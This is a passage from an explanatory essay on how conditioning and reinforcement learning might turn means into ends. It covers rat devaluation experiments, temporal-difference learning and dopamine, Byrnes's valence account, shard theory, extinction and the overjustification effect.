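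The devaluation test may mislead if rats are tested somewhere other than where the food was devalued. Burke and colleagues made the rats ill after they ate pellets in their home cages but tested them in a separate chamber. The rats could have learned that the pellets were bad at home and still expected good ones in the chamber. In *Sign-tracking behavior is sensitive to outcome devaluation in a devaluation context-dependent manner*, Amaya, Stott and Smith (2020) studied rats' attraction to a lever that appears before food. Whether devaluing the food reduced this attraction depended on where the researchers had devalued it.

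Their rats approached and handled a cue rather than working to make one appear, so the result doesn't refute Parkinson and colleagues. Burke and colleagues' related experiment also counts against the objection, because devaluing the food did stop rats from working for one of the cues. But a stronger test would devalue the food in the same chamber where the rats later work for the cue.

Other effects of a cue depend more on the reward. A cue for food can make a person or an animal work harder for that food, but *Cue-elicited food seeking is eliminated with aversive outcomes following outcome devaluation* (Eder, 2016) found that this effect disappeared when the food had become unpleasant. Peter Holland found that rats' reactions to a signal for food still depended on the food's value after extended training. Rigoli suggests that cues might become more resistant to devaluation as training continues,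 as well-practised actions do. Nobody has tested this for working to obtain a cue, and Holland's results suggest that more pairings may not be enough to make a cue's effects independent of the reward's value.

### Cues further from the reward

A cue can also pass on its value to another cue. In second-order conditioning, an animal is first shown a light followed by food, and then a tone followed by the light without food. The animal starts to react to the tone as well, although the tone has never come before food. We could model this with the Rescorla-Wagner rule by replacing R(t) with the current value of the light. If the light is worth 10 and α is 0.2, the value of the tone rises from 0 to 2 the first time the light follows it.

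Rigoli describes a 1980 study by Rescorla in which rats learned such a sequence before the researchers devalued the food. Afterwards the rats no longer reacted to the light, but they still reacted to the tone, which was further from the food in the sequence. Burke and colleagues cite a 1975 experiment by Holland and Rescorla as evidence of the same resistance to devaluation.

Rigoli infers that the light was partly a means and partly an end, whereas the tone was wanted entirely for itself. His evidence that the light was partly an end is that Parkinson and colleagues' rats still worked for such a cue after devaluation. But Parkinson and colleagues measured how much rats worked to produce a cue, while Rescorla measured how they reacted when one appeared. Rats might get excited when they hear a tone but not be willing to work to hear it again. Rigoli acknowledges that nobody has devalued the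 food and then tested whether rats will work for the tone.

If they would, and if people are similar, something several steps away from the original reward might be harder to devalue than something close to it. Suppose Anna came to associate being called kind with her parents' affection, and later giving money away with being called kind. She might still feel drawn to giving after she stopped caring about her parents' affection, and even about being called kind. But at each step she would also learn other things about giving, such as what it costs her and what it does for other people, whereas the rats had no comparable reasons to value the tone.

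### From a stored value to an end

Rigoli explains in two steps how a cue becomes an end. First, the animal learns a cached value for the cue through classical conditioning. This is a stored estimate of how good the cue is, and the animal can use it without working out what will follow. Later, when the animal decides what to do, the cached value enters its reward function. In his earlier example, if opening the fridge acquired a reward value of 3 instead of 0, a person would have a reason to open it even when she knew there was no chocolate inside.

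One objection is that cached values, by definition, can't enter the reward function. A cached value estimates future reward, whereas the reward function specifies what counts as reward. Rigoli answers that if we allow the reward function to be learned, we can't rule out in advance that cached values enter it, and that the rats' behaviour supports this. He is right that the definition can't settle what happens in a rat's brain, but the evidence for his explanation is not conclusive.

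On a simpler explanation, the light strengthens whatever the rat has just done, so the rat presses the lever more often. The light would be a reward in this sense even if the rat never thought ahead to it or planned to get it. Researchers could test this by letting the rat discover that pulling a chain also produces the light and then blocking the lever. A rat that wants the light should switch to the chain at once, before the light has strengthened chain-pulling. This switch would be better evidence that the light had become an end, especially if it persisted after the food was devalued.

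Rigoli also asks why evolution would produce animals that want things other than food, safety and their other needs. He suggests that wanting these things for themselves may save computation. Suppose a chess player has 30 possible moves at each turn and wants to look six turns ahead. There are 30⁶, or 729 million, sequences to consider. She can avoid most of this work by preferring moves that win a piece, without calculating how each piece will help her win the game. Similarly, someone who wants money for itself doesn't have to imagine everything he might buy with it before deciding whether to take a job.

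This argument explains why people would store values, but it doesn't fully explain why they would turn means into ends. A chess player can save effort by aiming to win pieces and still lose interest in them as soon as the game is over. Such subgoals already make planning easier, yet Rigoli himself classes them as means. Perhaps people would save less effort if they had to keep checking whether a subgoal was still useful, so they may rely on its stored value instead. This usually works but sometimes misleads them, which could explain the miser's love of money.

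### Money, tradition and the limits of the evidence

The decisive evidence so far comes from rats. Rigoli says the findings show convincingly that humans treat acquired incentives as ends, but the devaluation experiments he relies on tested rats working for cues paired with food. He also reviews some studies of people. In a 1976 study, children who had seen a visual cue followed by a reward were more likely than other children to perform an action that produced only the cue. In another study, people playing a gambling game avoided options whose winnings appeared with a cue they had learned to associate with punishment. As he describes them, neither study removed the value of the original outcome, so participants may have treated the cues as signs of what would follow.

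A devaluation test would be difficult to run on an important human value. Experimenters can make rats dislike a flavour within a few days, but they can't make someone indifferent to everything money buys or to the approval of everyone she knows. If Anna stopped caring what her parents thought and still gave, she might be giving to impress her friends, or because she had concluded that people in need have a claim on her. Mill's miser raises the same difficulty, since money can buy so many things that he would nearly always have something left to want it for.

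The behaviourist B. F. Skinner thought this versatility gives money its unusual appeal. He proposed that something paired with many kinds of reward becomes more valuable than something paired with only one. His other examples included good grades and being told "This is very good". Rigoli reports that experiments have given this idea modest support at best. He suggests instead that something's value depends on the number of settings in which it leads to reward. On this view, someone who has used money in many towns should value it more than someone who has used it in a single market. Researchers have not tested this systematically.

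Values such as generosity and tradition are abstract, so they are even less like the rats' lights and tones. Rigoli suggests how people might still learn them. Suppose that other people's approval has taught someone to enjoy attending religious services, wearing traditional clothes and deferring to his parents. His brain might identify respect for tradition as what these activities have in common. He could then start to care about tradition in general and follow it in situations where nobody has rewarded him for doing so, such as burying a relative or naming a child. Rigoli stresses that this is speculative and untested.

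Even if people do generalise in this way, the same experiences fit more than one generalisation. Someone might conclude that religious services, traditional clothes and deference all respect tradition, or equally that they all please his parents. If he drew the second conclusion, he would have learned a more general means to approval and no new end. To find out which he had learned, we would need cases in which respecting tradition would not please his parents, such as when they want him to abandon a custom.

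Anna's parents could reward only particular acts, such as handing over a doll, and not generosity itself. For the idea of generosity to gain value as a light does when an experimenter pairs it with food, Anna would have to be thinking of the idea when the praise came, or later connect it with thoughts that already felt good.

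## How an idea comes to feel good

Unlike the rats' lights, most of the ideas people care about, such as justice or their country, don't regularly come just before a reward. If conditioning explains why these ideas feel good, one thought must be able to gain value from another.

### Learning from whatever comes next

Temporal-difference learning is a mathematical account of how this could happen. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto brought it into psychology and biology in the early 1980s. Whereas the Rescorla-Wagner rule updates a cue's value from the reward that follows, this rule also uses the value of the next state, so learning can begin before any reward arrives:

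V(X) ← V(X) + α[r + γV(Y) − V(X)]

X is the current state and Y is the one that follows it. V(X) and V(Y) are the learner's estimates of the reward to expect from each state onwards, and r is any reward X brings directly. The learning rate α works as it does in the Rescorla-Wagner rule. The discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones.

The rule follows from what V means. The value of X is the expected total of the rewards from X onwards, r + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. Everything after the first term is γ times the total counted from Y, so if both estimates are correct, V(X) should equal r + γV(Y) on average. The part of the rule in square brackets is the difference between the two, called the prediction error. The learner can calculate this error as soon as it reaches Y, without waiting for the later rewards and remembering which states led to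 them.

Suppose that Anna, at nineteen, has friends who campaign for a political cause. Thinking about the cause (X) regularly makes her think of the welcome these friends give her (Y), and the thought of the welcome is worth 10 to her. The cause brings her no direct reward, so r = 0. With α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the value of the cause moves towards 0.9 × 10 = 9:

| Occasion | Value before | Prediction error | Value after |
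|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 9 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 6.75 |
| 3 | 6.75 | 2.25 | 7.9 |
| 4 | 7.9 | 1.1 | 8.4 |

After n occasions, the value is 9 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ). Anna now finds the cause appealing, although she may never have heard an argument for it. If her friends had campaigned for the opposite cause, its value would have come close to 9 in the same way.

Things that remind Anna of the cause can gain value in the same way. If a badge regularly makes her think of the cause, the value of the badge approaches 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. A thought seven steps away from the welcome could still be worth about 4.8, but with a discount factor of 0.5, a thought only three steps away would be worth 1.25. How far value can spread from its source therefore depends heavily on the discount factor γ, and the 0.9 used here is an assumption.

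The example also keeps the value of the welcome fixed at 10. If the welcome never led to anything rewarding, the same rule would lower its value, and the value of the cause would then fall too. So the cause's value ultimately has to come from a reward. Like the Rescorla-Wagner rule, this one doesn't settle whether Anna cares about the cause for itself or only as a way to be welcome.

### Dopamine and prediction errors

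The best-known evidence that brains learn in this way comes from neurons that release dopamine. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, compared the rule with recordings from single neurons in awake monkeys. In one task, a monkey received a drop of juice for touching a lever after a small light came on. At first, most of the dopamine neurons fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, their firing dropped below its normal rate when the juice would have come, more than a second after the light.

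We would expect this pattern if the neurons signal prediction errors. Suppose the juice is worth 10. Before training the monkey expects nothing, so the error is 10 − 0 = 10. After training it expects the juice, so the error is 10 − 10 = 0. If the juice doesn't come, the error is 0 − 10 = −10. The burst at the light fits too, because the light comes on unpredictably and raises the monkey's expectation of reward. If the neurons signalled pleasure instead, they should have kept firing at the juice, which the monkey presumably still enjoyed.

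The neurons responded in much the same way to a piece of apple as to juice. This suggests that they signal how much better things are than expected but not what the good thing is, like the single number in the rule. The neurons also fired at new objects for the first few presentations, which fits the theory less well. Very few of them responded to cues for unpleasant events, so the recordings support the theory better for rewards than for punishments.

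Later research has generally found the same pattern. *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* describes the dopamine responses to both cue and reward as a good match for prediction errors. But it also argues that the burst at the cue may directly drive the animal's reaction as well as teach it. If so, how eagerly an animal reacts to a cue is not a pure measure of the value it has stored.

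A recent challenge comes from evidence that animals learn in fewer trials when the trials are further apart. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (2026), Burke, Taylor and colleagues taught thirsty mice that a short tone came before sugar water. Mice that waited about a minute between trials needed an average of 94 trials to learn, while those that waited about ten minutes needed 8.8, so both groups took about the same total time. The dopamine response to the tone also appeared after about a tenth as many trials in the group with the longer wait. In a version with electric shocks, mice that waited three times as long between shocks learned in a third as many trials.

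Psychologists already knew that people and animals learn more from each experience when the experiences are spread out, which is why teachers advise students against cramming. But standard versions of temporal-difference learning don't predict that learning per trial should increase in exact proportion to the time between rewards. A defender of the theory could make the learning rate, α, ten times larger when rewards are ten times rarer, but would need to justify the change. The researchers instead propose that the brain learns backwards, updating its estimate of which cues tend to come before a reward when the reward arrives.

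This dispute is not settled. Qian and colleagues tested whether animals learn by looking forward from a cue or back from a reward, and concluded that they look forward. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* replies that animals may treat different cues for the same reward as equivalent, which could produce these results even if animals learn by looking back. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* adds that whether dopamine rises gradually before a reward depends on the time between trials. Temporal-difference learning can explain this only if γ also changes with that time.

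Another objection is that the theory doesn't predict how much animals will do. *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events* points out that models descended from Rescorla and Wagner's predict the strength of an association but don't specify how that strength relates to behaviour. If the cause had a value of 9 for Anna, we would know that she likes it more than something worth 5, but not how many evenings she would spend campaigning.

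Researchers have firmly established that many dopamine neurons respond to unexpected reward and to cues that predict reward. They are much less certain that the brain uses the temporal-difference rule to learn from these signals. The experiments used lights, tones and smells as cues, so they haven't shown that an abstract idea gains value in the same way.

### Byrnes on the valence of concepts

In *[Valence series] 2. Valence & Normativity*, Steven Byrnes, an AI alignment researcher, extends this kind of learning to ideas. The post is part of a blog series, and in it he proposes an account of how the brain works, arguing mostly from everyday examples. He says only that the brain's learning algorithm has "some relation" to temporal-difference learning, so he is not committed to the exact rule.

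Byrnes thinks all valence comes, directly or indirectly, from innate drives. These are genetically specified circuits that make pain bad and eating when hungry good. He suspects there are hundreds of others, including one for feeling liked or admired. He distinguishes these drives from goals such as getting out of debt, which require a person to have learned what debt is, whereas an innate drive only produces a signal in certain situations.

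A thought can get its valence directly from a drive, as when a hungry person starts to eat. Otherwise the brain guesses its valence from past experience, and the guess becomes the actual valence. If opening Twitter has often led to a notification that someone liked a post, opening Twitter takes on some of the notification's valence. Byrnes believes the same thing happens when one thought leads to another. Anna could therefore come to like the cause more while lying in bed, if thinking about it kept reminding her of her friends.

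Two thoughts can also change each other's valence. In *[Valence series] 1. Introduction*, Byrnes describes someone with mixed feelings about going to the gym. The thought of keeping a New Year's resolution by going has positive valence, and the thought of the loud, cold, smelly room has negative valence. The trip itself has no single valence. In the second post, he suggests that if the person switches quickly between the two thoughts, the resolution may become less motivating and the noise and cold less unpleasant.

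The valence of a broad concept such as "capitalism" is harder to interpret. If the thought of standing up has positive valence, the person is inclined to stand up, but liking capitalism doesn't incline her to any particular act. Byrnes argues that the valence of a concept works as a rule of thumb for judging plans. If "capitalism" has positive valence for someone, plans and possible futures will seem better to her the more they involve capitalism.

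He proposes that the valence of a thought is roughly a weighted average of the valences of its parts, where the weights depend on what the person is paying attention to. Suppose the council plans to let private companies run the buses in order to lower fares. For one voter, "capitalism" has a valence of −4 and "cheaper fares" has a valence of 6. If she pays equal attention to both, the plan's valence is 0.5 × (−4) + 0.5 × 6 = 1, and she is inclined to support it. If an opponent gets her to put 80 per cent of her attention on capitalism, the plan's valence is 0.8 × (−4) + 0.2 × 6 = −2, and she is inclined to oppose it, even though she has learned nothing new about the buses.

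This could explain why people argue over whether to be for or against something as vague as capitalism. Byrnes borrows the blogger Scott Alexander's description of such arguments, in which one side connects the concept with as many good things as it can and the other connects it with bad things. Whoever succeeds has an advantage when people discuss particular facts and policies. Byrnes says that he likes "capitalism" and a friend strongly dislikes it, yet they tend to agree about specific economic policies. They also disagree about what counts as capitalism, and the two disagreements mostly cancel out.

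The rule of thumb works badly when a concept covers very different things. "Religion", for instance, includes ancient Shinto rituals and a Pope-themed souvenir that Byrnes once bought at the Vatican. Someone with a strong feeling about religion may misjudge some of these things, or decide that the exceptions aren't really religion. Byrnes recommends asking what exactly a plan involves. But he doesn't think people could do without such rules, because they need some way to assess new plans.

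He applies the same account to moral argument. Someone told that trousers should have an even number of belt loops because an odd number would be bad has no reason to care, but may well care on hearing that a principle would bring justice to the oppressed, because the idea of justice for the oppressed already has positive valence. On this view, thinking over a moral question means having further thoughts, each with its own valence. When Anna decided at nineteen that generosity was right, she would have been relying on things she already found good or bad.

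Byrnes's account can explain more about Anna than the rat experiments with lights and tones can. If "generous" has positive valence for her, any plan that strikes her as generous will seem better, including giving money away or sharing credit at work, even though her parents praised her only for sharing toys. But the account doesn't show whether generosity is an end for her, because a means can also have positive valence. Byrnes says the thought of walking to get candy can have positive valence because the person wants the candy. His definition of values doesn't resolve this, because he uses the word mainly for what people say they care about, which can differ from what they want.

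### Why valence does not simply add up

A weighted average gives the wrong answer when people think about opposing something they dislike. The more someone hates an enemy, the more she usually likes the idea of fighting it. But the thought of fighting the enemy includes the enemy, so if its valence were a weighted average of the valences of its parts, she would like the idea less the more she hated the enemy.

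Byrnes rewrote his answer to this problem in June 2026. He distinguishes the brain's learned guess about valence from the actual valence, and claims that only the guess is roughly additive. The two are often the same, but an innate drive can override the guess, and then the actual valence depends on how that drive works. Byrnes thinks this explains why people can enjoy the thought of an enemy's defeat.

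Byrnes explains differently how the absence of something bad comes to feel good. A driver who likes the thought of avoiding traffic may mostly be imagining a clear road, which is good in itself. Or she may switch between imagining the traffic, which makes her anxious, and remembering that she will avoid it, which brings relief. Byrnes thinks the relief probably involves innate drives too, but he isn't sure of the details.

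The revision deals with the counterexamples but makes the theory harder to test. Whenever the valences of a thought's parts don't add up to the valence of the whole, Byrnes can say that a drive overrode the guess. To rule this out, he would need to specify in advance what the drives are and when they act. Some cases also have no obvious drive behind them. A shopkeeper may be pleased to read that the government has dropped an accounting rule she dislikes. Byrnes could call this relief, but she may have felt no anxiety about the rule. She could also have learned the valence of "dropping a bad rule" as a unit, but then it is unclear how to divide a thought into the parts whose valences should be added.

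### Shard theory

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed a different theory, the shard theory of human values, on the AI Alignment Forum in 2022. They use "value" to mean any influence on decisions that reward has built up and that becomes active in particular contexts. They call these influences shards.

The main example is a baby who drinks juice. The sweetness triggers an innate reward signal, which strengthens the brain processes that were active just beforehand, such as those that made the baby reach for a pouch in front of it. The next time the baby sees a pouch, it is more likely to reach for it, almost by reflex. Later, reward also strengthens moving around to find a pouch that is out of sight, and then working out where one might be.

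CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the research centre where Turner was a postdoc, applies the same mechanism to friendship. When a person sees her friend smile, the reward strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to spend time with the friend or to tell a joke. These thoughts become more likely in similar situations, and over time they form an influence in favour of friendship. Anna could have acquired an influence in favour of sharing in the same way, from her parents' praise.

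In *Shard Theory*, David Udell explains why such learning might produce many different values. The innate circuits that detect sugar on the tongue can't identify which of the baby's thoughts helped it find the sugar, so they might strengthen everything that started in the last thirty seconds. Some useless movements would be strengthened too, but they wouldn't lead to reward reliably enough to gain much strength, while anything that often accompanied reward would keep getting stronger. A child whose mother gave her red lollipops could come to want lollipops, the colour red and her mother's company.

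Shard theory differs from Byrnes's account mainly in holding that different influences are active in different contexts. In Byrnes's account, a single signal determines whether any thought stays in mind. Udell uses shard theory to explain why someone might carefully avoid bars for weeks and then drink heavily when he sees alcohol. The influences that keep him away from bars control his behaviour until seeing a drink activates the one that favours drinking.

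But context-dependence also makes it harder for shard theory to explain values in the sense used here, since these apply across many situations. If Anna's parents praised her only for sharing toys at home, the theory gives her a tendency to share toys at home. To explain her secret donations at thirty-five, a shard theorist would have to say that later rewards came in many other settings, or that she recognised the settings as similar. Udell expects shards to respond to a wider range of situations as they grow and join together, but neither he nor CHAI gives a rule for how far a particular influence should spread.

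Apart from the objection that values are partly heritable, the main criticism of shard theory's learning mechanism is that it neglects top-down influences, in which a person's plans and beliefs direct her attention and override what reward has taught her. For example, an adult may reach for juice without thinking, then remember that it belongs to a colleague or that she is on a diet. If someone then tells her that strict diets are bad for mental health, she may decide to drink juice after all, before any reward has reinforced that decision. People learn many of the ideas behind their long-term plans from instruction and imitation, so a theory based only on their own rewards leaves out much of this learning.

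A shard theorist can reply that the diet also depends on a shard, a general influence in favour of health. But we then need to know how reward built that influence. Perhaps Anna's parents approved when she ate vegetables, and what she later learned about sugar became connected with her wish to be healthy. This is possible, but the explanation then depends mostly on her understanding of what is healthy, which the theory assumes without explaining. Also, if any conscious plan can count as a shard, it is hard to see what evidence could show that a plan was not a shard.

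Udell accepts a related difficulty. As people get older, they become better at recognising their past mistakes, sometimes long afterwards and without any new punishment. This improved understanding shouldn't be able to affect what the innate circuits strengthen. He suggests that people may learn to control which thoughts they practise, but admits that shard theory has no good account of this. He says such problems might prove the theory false, and that it will probably not work out.

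### Salt and sugar water

Both proposals depend on learning from past reward, so a useful test is to change an animal's needs in a way it has never experienced. Two experiments on rats gave results that seem to conflict.

Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge ran the first, often called the Dead Sea salt experiment. Their rats had never been short of salt. Each time a small stick came out of the cage wall with a sound, a device sprayed extremely salty water into the rat's mouth eight seconds later. The rats quickly learned to dislike the stick, and one pressed itself against the opposite wall. The experimenters then injected the rats with two chemicals that make an animal feel severely short of salt. When the stick next appeared, the rats went straight to it, jumped on it and gnawed it, although they had never tasted salt while short of it.

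In the second experiment, Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. Then they made the rats thirsty instead of hungry and disconnected both devices. Sugar water would now have been more useful than dry pellets, but the rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain. Other rats that had previously been given both rewards while thirsty strongly preferred the lever. The rats apparently had to learn from experience that sugar water is especially good when they are thirsty.

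The salt result is a problem for any theory in which a cue has only a stored value. If the stick was worth −10 when the rats last saw it, it should still have been worth −10 after the injection, because nothing had happened since to correct the estimate. Such a theory would predict the sugar-water result.

Shard theory has a similar difficulty. Every time the rats had seen the stick, something unpleasant followed, so reward could not have strengthened a tendency to approach it. Treating a lack of salt as a new context doesn't help, because the rats had never received a reward in that context. The theory allows for some innate reflexes, and approaching signs of salt could be one of them, but rats can't be born knowing that a particular stick means salt. Something innate must have used what they had learned about the stick. Thirst does fit shard theory well as a context, since the rats preferred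 the lever only if they had drunk sugar water while thirsty.

Byrnes explains both results by supposing that the brain makes two kinds of prediction: a general guess about valence, learned from the past, and predictions of specific bodily events, such as salt in the mouth. Innate circuits compare the bodily predictions with what the body currently needs. The stick led the rats to expect salt within seconds, and once they lacked salt, an innate circuit made that expectation attractive. In the sugar-water experiment, the rats had to press the lever, walk to the dispenser and open a flap before they could drink. Byrnes suggests that bodily predictions fade over a few steps or seconds, while the general guess can spread much further. At the lever, then, the rats would have had only the general guess, which they had learned while hungry.

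An earlier finding supports this explanation. In Balleine's 1992 experiment, full rats kept pressing the lever for food but didn't often open the flap to reach it. Being full affected how often they opened the flap at once, but affected their lever pressing only after learning. The smell of food behind the flap could explain the difference, but a later experiment also found that rats needed less new experience to adjust when the action was closer to the reward.

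Dickinson noticed something similar in himself on holiday in Sicily. One afternoon he ate watermelon, then drank too much wine and was sick that evening. The next morning he was thirsty and set out to find more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he saw it on the stalls, and he gagged when he put some in his mouth.

These results and the anecdote fit Byrnes's explanation, but he already knew of the experiments when he developed it. The two experiments also differed in more than the distance between the cue and the outcome. One used salt and an innate need for it, while the other used sugar water, which rats can want for its taste or calories as well as for the water. A stronger test would change only the distance. If Byrnes is right, rats that have to take several steps to reach salt should be slower to seek it when they first need it, and thirsty rats should respond at once to a cue that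 comes immediately before sugar water in the mouth.

The dopamine system can also adjust quickly to a change in need. Papageorgiou, Baudonnat and colleagues (2016), in *Mesolimbic Dopamine Encodes Prediction Errors in a State-Dependent Manner*, gave rats a choice between food and sugar water after letting them have their fill of one. The rats released less dopamine for the reward they had just filled up on, and more for sugar water after they had filled up on food. These changes disappeared when the rats were hungry again. So dopamine signals don't depend only on how good a reward was in the past. But the rats had already tried both rewards, so the experiment doesn't show whether they could judge a reward correctly in a state they had never been in.

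A political cause is connected to bodily needs much less directly than a lever is to a drink, so if Byrnes is right, its appeal should depend mostly on the general guess about valence, which can be out of date. Anna might stop caring whether her friends welcome her and still feel drawn to their cause, at least until she goes to another meeting and finds she no longer enjoys being there.

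## What happens to a learned value when the rewards stop

A conditioned response usually fades once the reward stops following it, which psychologists call extinction. If Anna came to value generosity through her parents' praise, that value should have faded over years of giving in secret, without praise.

The Rescorla-Wagner rule, which changes a value by a fraction α of each prediction error, implies that a learned value should fade quickly once the rewards stop. Suppose giving is worth 10 to Anna, α is 0.2 and the reward is now 0. Her first secret gift produces a prediction error of 0 − 10 = −10, so the value falls by 2, to 8. The next two gifts bring it down to 6.4 and 5.12. After n gifts the value is 10 × 0.8ⁿ, which is 1.07 after ten gifts and 0.12 after twenty. By then she should care about giving hardly more than someone who was never praised for it.

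The rule also implies that extinction erases what the learner knew. A light whose value has fallen from 10 to 0 has the same value as a light that was never followed by food, and the rule records nothing else. *The computational nature of memory modification* calls this implication the rule's main weakness and reports wide agreement that it is wrong, because extinguished responses can return without new training.

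### How extinguished responses return

*Context, Ambiguity, and Unlearning* (Bouton, 2002) reviews several ways a response can return after it has stopped. In renewal, the response returns because the setting changes. For example, rats learn in one chamber that a signal comes before a shock, then receive the signal without the shock in another chamber until they stop showing fear. When they are back in the first chamber, the signal frightens them again. In one experiment, rats received eight pairings of the signal with shock, then 84 trials without shock. They stopped showing fear after about 20 of those trials, but the other 60 or so did not prevent renewal.

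Renewal also happens with rewards. Hans Crombag and Yavin Shaham trained rats to press a lever for a mixture of heroin and cocaine, then gave some of them 20 sessions in a different chamber where the lever delivered nothing. Back in the original chamber, these rats pressed about as often as they had at the start of extinction, although the lever still delivered nothing.

In reinstatement, the response returns because the learner meets the original reward or punishment again without the cue. If a rat has stopped fearing a tone and then receives a few shocks without the tone, the tone can frighten it again the next day. Bouton found this only when the shocks came in the place where the rat later heard the tone, perhaps because the rat had learned that the place was dangerous. In spontaneous recovery, which Pavlov discovered, the response returns simply because time has passed.

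Suppose Anna, as a child, stopped sharing at a school where nobody praised her for it. If she shared again when she went home for the holidays, that would be renewal. If she shared again at school after a teacher praised her for something unrelated, that would be reinstatement. If she shared again after a few months in which nothing else had changed, that would be spontaneous recovery. If she had found that telling jokes won her approval, and went back to sharing when her classmates stopped laughing, that would be what Bernal-Gamboa, Gámez and Podlesnik (2026) call resurgence in *Additivity of resurgence and spontaneous recovery*.

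Bouton concludes that extinction adds new learning and leaves the old learning in place. The signal then has two meanings, and the setting determines which applies, just as "Fire!" means one thing in a cinema and another on a shooting range. If he is right, a reminder of extinction should keep the old response from returning. Bradley Collins and Thomas Brandon tested this with social drinkers, who saw and smelled beer seven to ten times in a distinctive room. Their urge to drink weakened and they salivated less. In a different room, between 69 and 92 per cent of the lost response returned, but less returned if they used the same pencil and clipboard as in the first room.

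Bouton reports that what an animal learns first about a signal carries over well to other places and times, whereas what it learns second tends to apply only where the animal learned it. This helps explain why, as *Renewal of spatial response distributions in rats* notes, problem behaviour that therapists have reduced often returns when the person goes home or gets a new caregiver.

Extinction may sometimes erase the original learning. *Translational neuroscience measures of fear conditioning across development* says most research supports the view that extinction is new learning, but it cites data suggesting that some fear memories disappear. Even if the old learning always survives, that alone would not explain Anna's generosity. She cares about generosity across many situations and never stopped giving, whereas the old response stops and comes back only when someone returns to the right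 room.

### Likings that outlast the pairing

Extinction weakens likings even less than it weakens fears and lever pressing. In the meta-analysis by Hofmann and colleagues, a substantial evaluative conditioning effect remained after extinction. *The influence of extinction and counterconditioning procedures on operant evaluative conditioning* (Hughes, Mattavelli and colleagues, 2020) reports seven online experiments, with 1,071 participants, on likings that people acquire through their own actions.

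During training, a picture of food appeared and the participant pressed a key, which replaced the picture with an invented brand name. One brand always followed pleasant food and another always followed unpleasant food. On other trials, participants saw one of two Chinese characters and pressed a different key, which brought up one of the same two brands. The characters were connected with food only through the brands. Participants came to prefer the brand that followed pleasant food (d = 1.25 across the experiments) and the character that led to that brand (d = 0.93).

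Some participants then went through an extinction phase. Depending on the experiment, the brand stopped appearing after the food, after the characters or after both, or the brands and characters appeared one at a time. On average this changed the preference between brands by d = 0.02, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.23 to 0.28, and the preference between characters by 0.06. The average for brands is hard to interpret, because one procedure kept showing the brands after the food and strengthened the preference, as the researchers expected. Ratings of the brands fell only when the brands stopped appearing altogether (d = −0.44), and a similar procedure in the last experiment did not reproduce the drop. Leaving out the participants who failed to learn the task did not change the conclusion.

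In counterconditioning, experimenters pair a thing with the opposite of what it came with before. Only one of the seven experiments did this to the brands, so that the brand that had followed pleasant food now followed unpleasant food, and vice versa. Participants who went through this reversal showed a much smaller preference in their ratings than those who didn't (d = −1.07). But the two groups answered similarly when asked which brand of milk they would choose in a supermarket. Each person made only one imaginary choice, so the researchers could easily have missed a real difference.

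The view that people form beliefs from pairings could explain why reversing the pairing does more than ending it. Someone who thinks of Morag as the brand that goes with nice food has no reason to change her mind when it stops appearing with food, but she does when it starts appearing with rotten food. An automatic link could also explain the difference, as long as the link strengthens when two things occur together and doesn't weaken when they occur apart.

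Counterconditioning doesn't erase the earlier learning either. Bouton describes rats that first learned that a tone meant shock and then that it meant food. Their fear gave way to an interest in food, but the fear came back when they returned to the chamber where they had first been shocked, when they received more shocks, or after 28 days.

People can also keep wanting something after they stop expecting it. *Learned Overeating* reviews experiments in which a cue came before food and later appeared without it. Participants' desire to eat fell, but it often stayed higher for that cue than for a cue never paired with food, even when the experimenters told them no more food would follow. So their desire did not depend entirely on expecting food. It may still have depended on liking the food, which they presumably still did, and only a devaluation test could rule that out.

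### Paying people for what they already enjoy

Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett reported in 1973 that children can end up less interested in an activity after a reward stops than they were before it was offered. In the cases described so far, people at worst returned to where they started. The researchers put attractive drawing materials in nursery-school classrooms during free play and selected the children who showed an interest in them. In a separate room, one group agreed to draw in order to get a "Good Player" certificate, a second group drew and then received the certificate as a surprise, and a third drew and received nothing. Two weeks later, the materials were back in the classrooms, and no certificates were offered. The children who had drawn for the certificate now spent less time with the materials than either of the other groups, and less than they had before the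 experiment.

The Rescorla-Wagner rule can't produce this result. Suppose drawing is worth 4 to a child for the fun of it, and the certificate adds 6. The value of drawing rises towards 10 while the certificates last and falls back towards 4 when they stop, but never below it. Under this rule, the child should end up at least as keen on drawing as the others.

The researchers called the result overjustification. In their explanation, a child who draws to get a certificate comes to think he draws for certificates, so he sees less reason to draw when there are none. Surprise certificates did not have this effect because the children could not have been drawing to get them. This explanation depends on what the child concludes about his own motives, which the learning rule does not include. It also reverses Mill's account, because the reward turns drawing from an end into a means.

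Later meta-analyses disagreed about how often this happens. In 1994 Judy Cameron and David Pierce combined 96 experiments and concluded that rewards do not, overall, reduce people's interest in an activity. They found harm only when people expected a tangible reward and received it simply for doing the task. Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan replied in 1999 with a meta-analysis of 128 studies. According to *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, they found that tangible rewards reduced how much people later chose to do the activity, whether the reward was for taking part, finishing or doing well. The effect was stronger in children than in college students.

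Part of the dispute was about which experiments to combine. Deci and his colleagues objected that Cameron and Pierce had mixed dull tasks with interesting ones, and a reward can't reduce an interest that people never had. When Cameron and Pierce separated the two in 2001, they too found that expected prizes for interesting tasks did harm if the prizes had little to do with how well people performed. They still denied that rewards for good performance do harm. *Reward Salience and Choice in a Controlling Context* sets out the two theories of motivation behind this disagreement. In one, a reward adds to a person's other reasons for acting, while in the other, people need to feel free and competent, and a reward can make them feel controlled.

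More recent work has narrowed the claim, but researchers still disagree about it. According to *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, later syntheses found that incentives and interest both help predict performance, and that an incentive's effect depends on how directly it is tied to the behaviour being measured. Results also depend on how researchers measure interest. *How to deal with the unmotivated medical student in small group sessions?* summarises a meta-analysis in which tangible rewards had a much weaker effect on the interest people reported than on what they chose to do.

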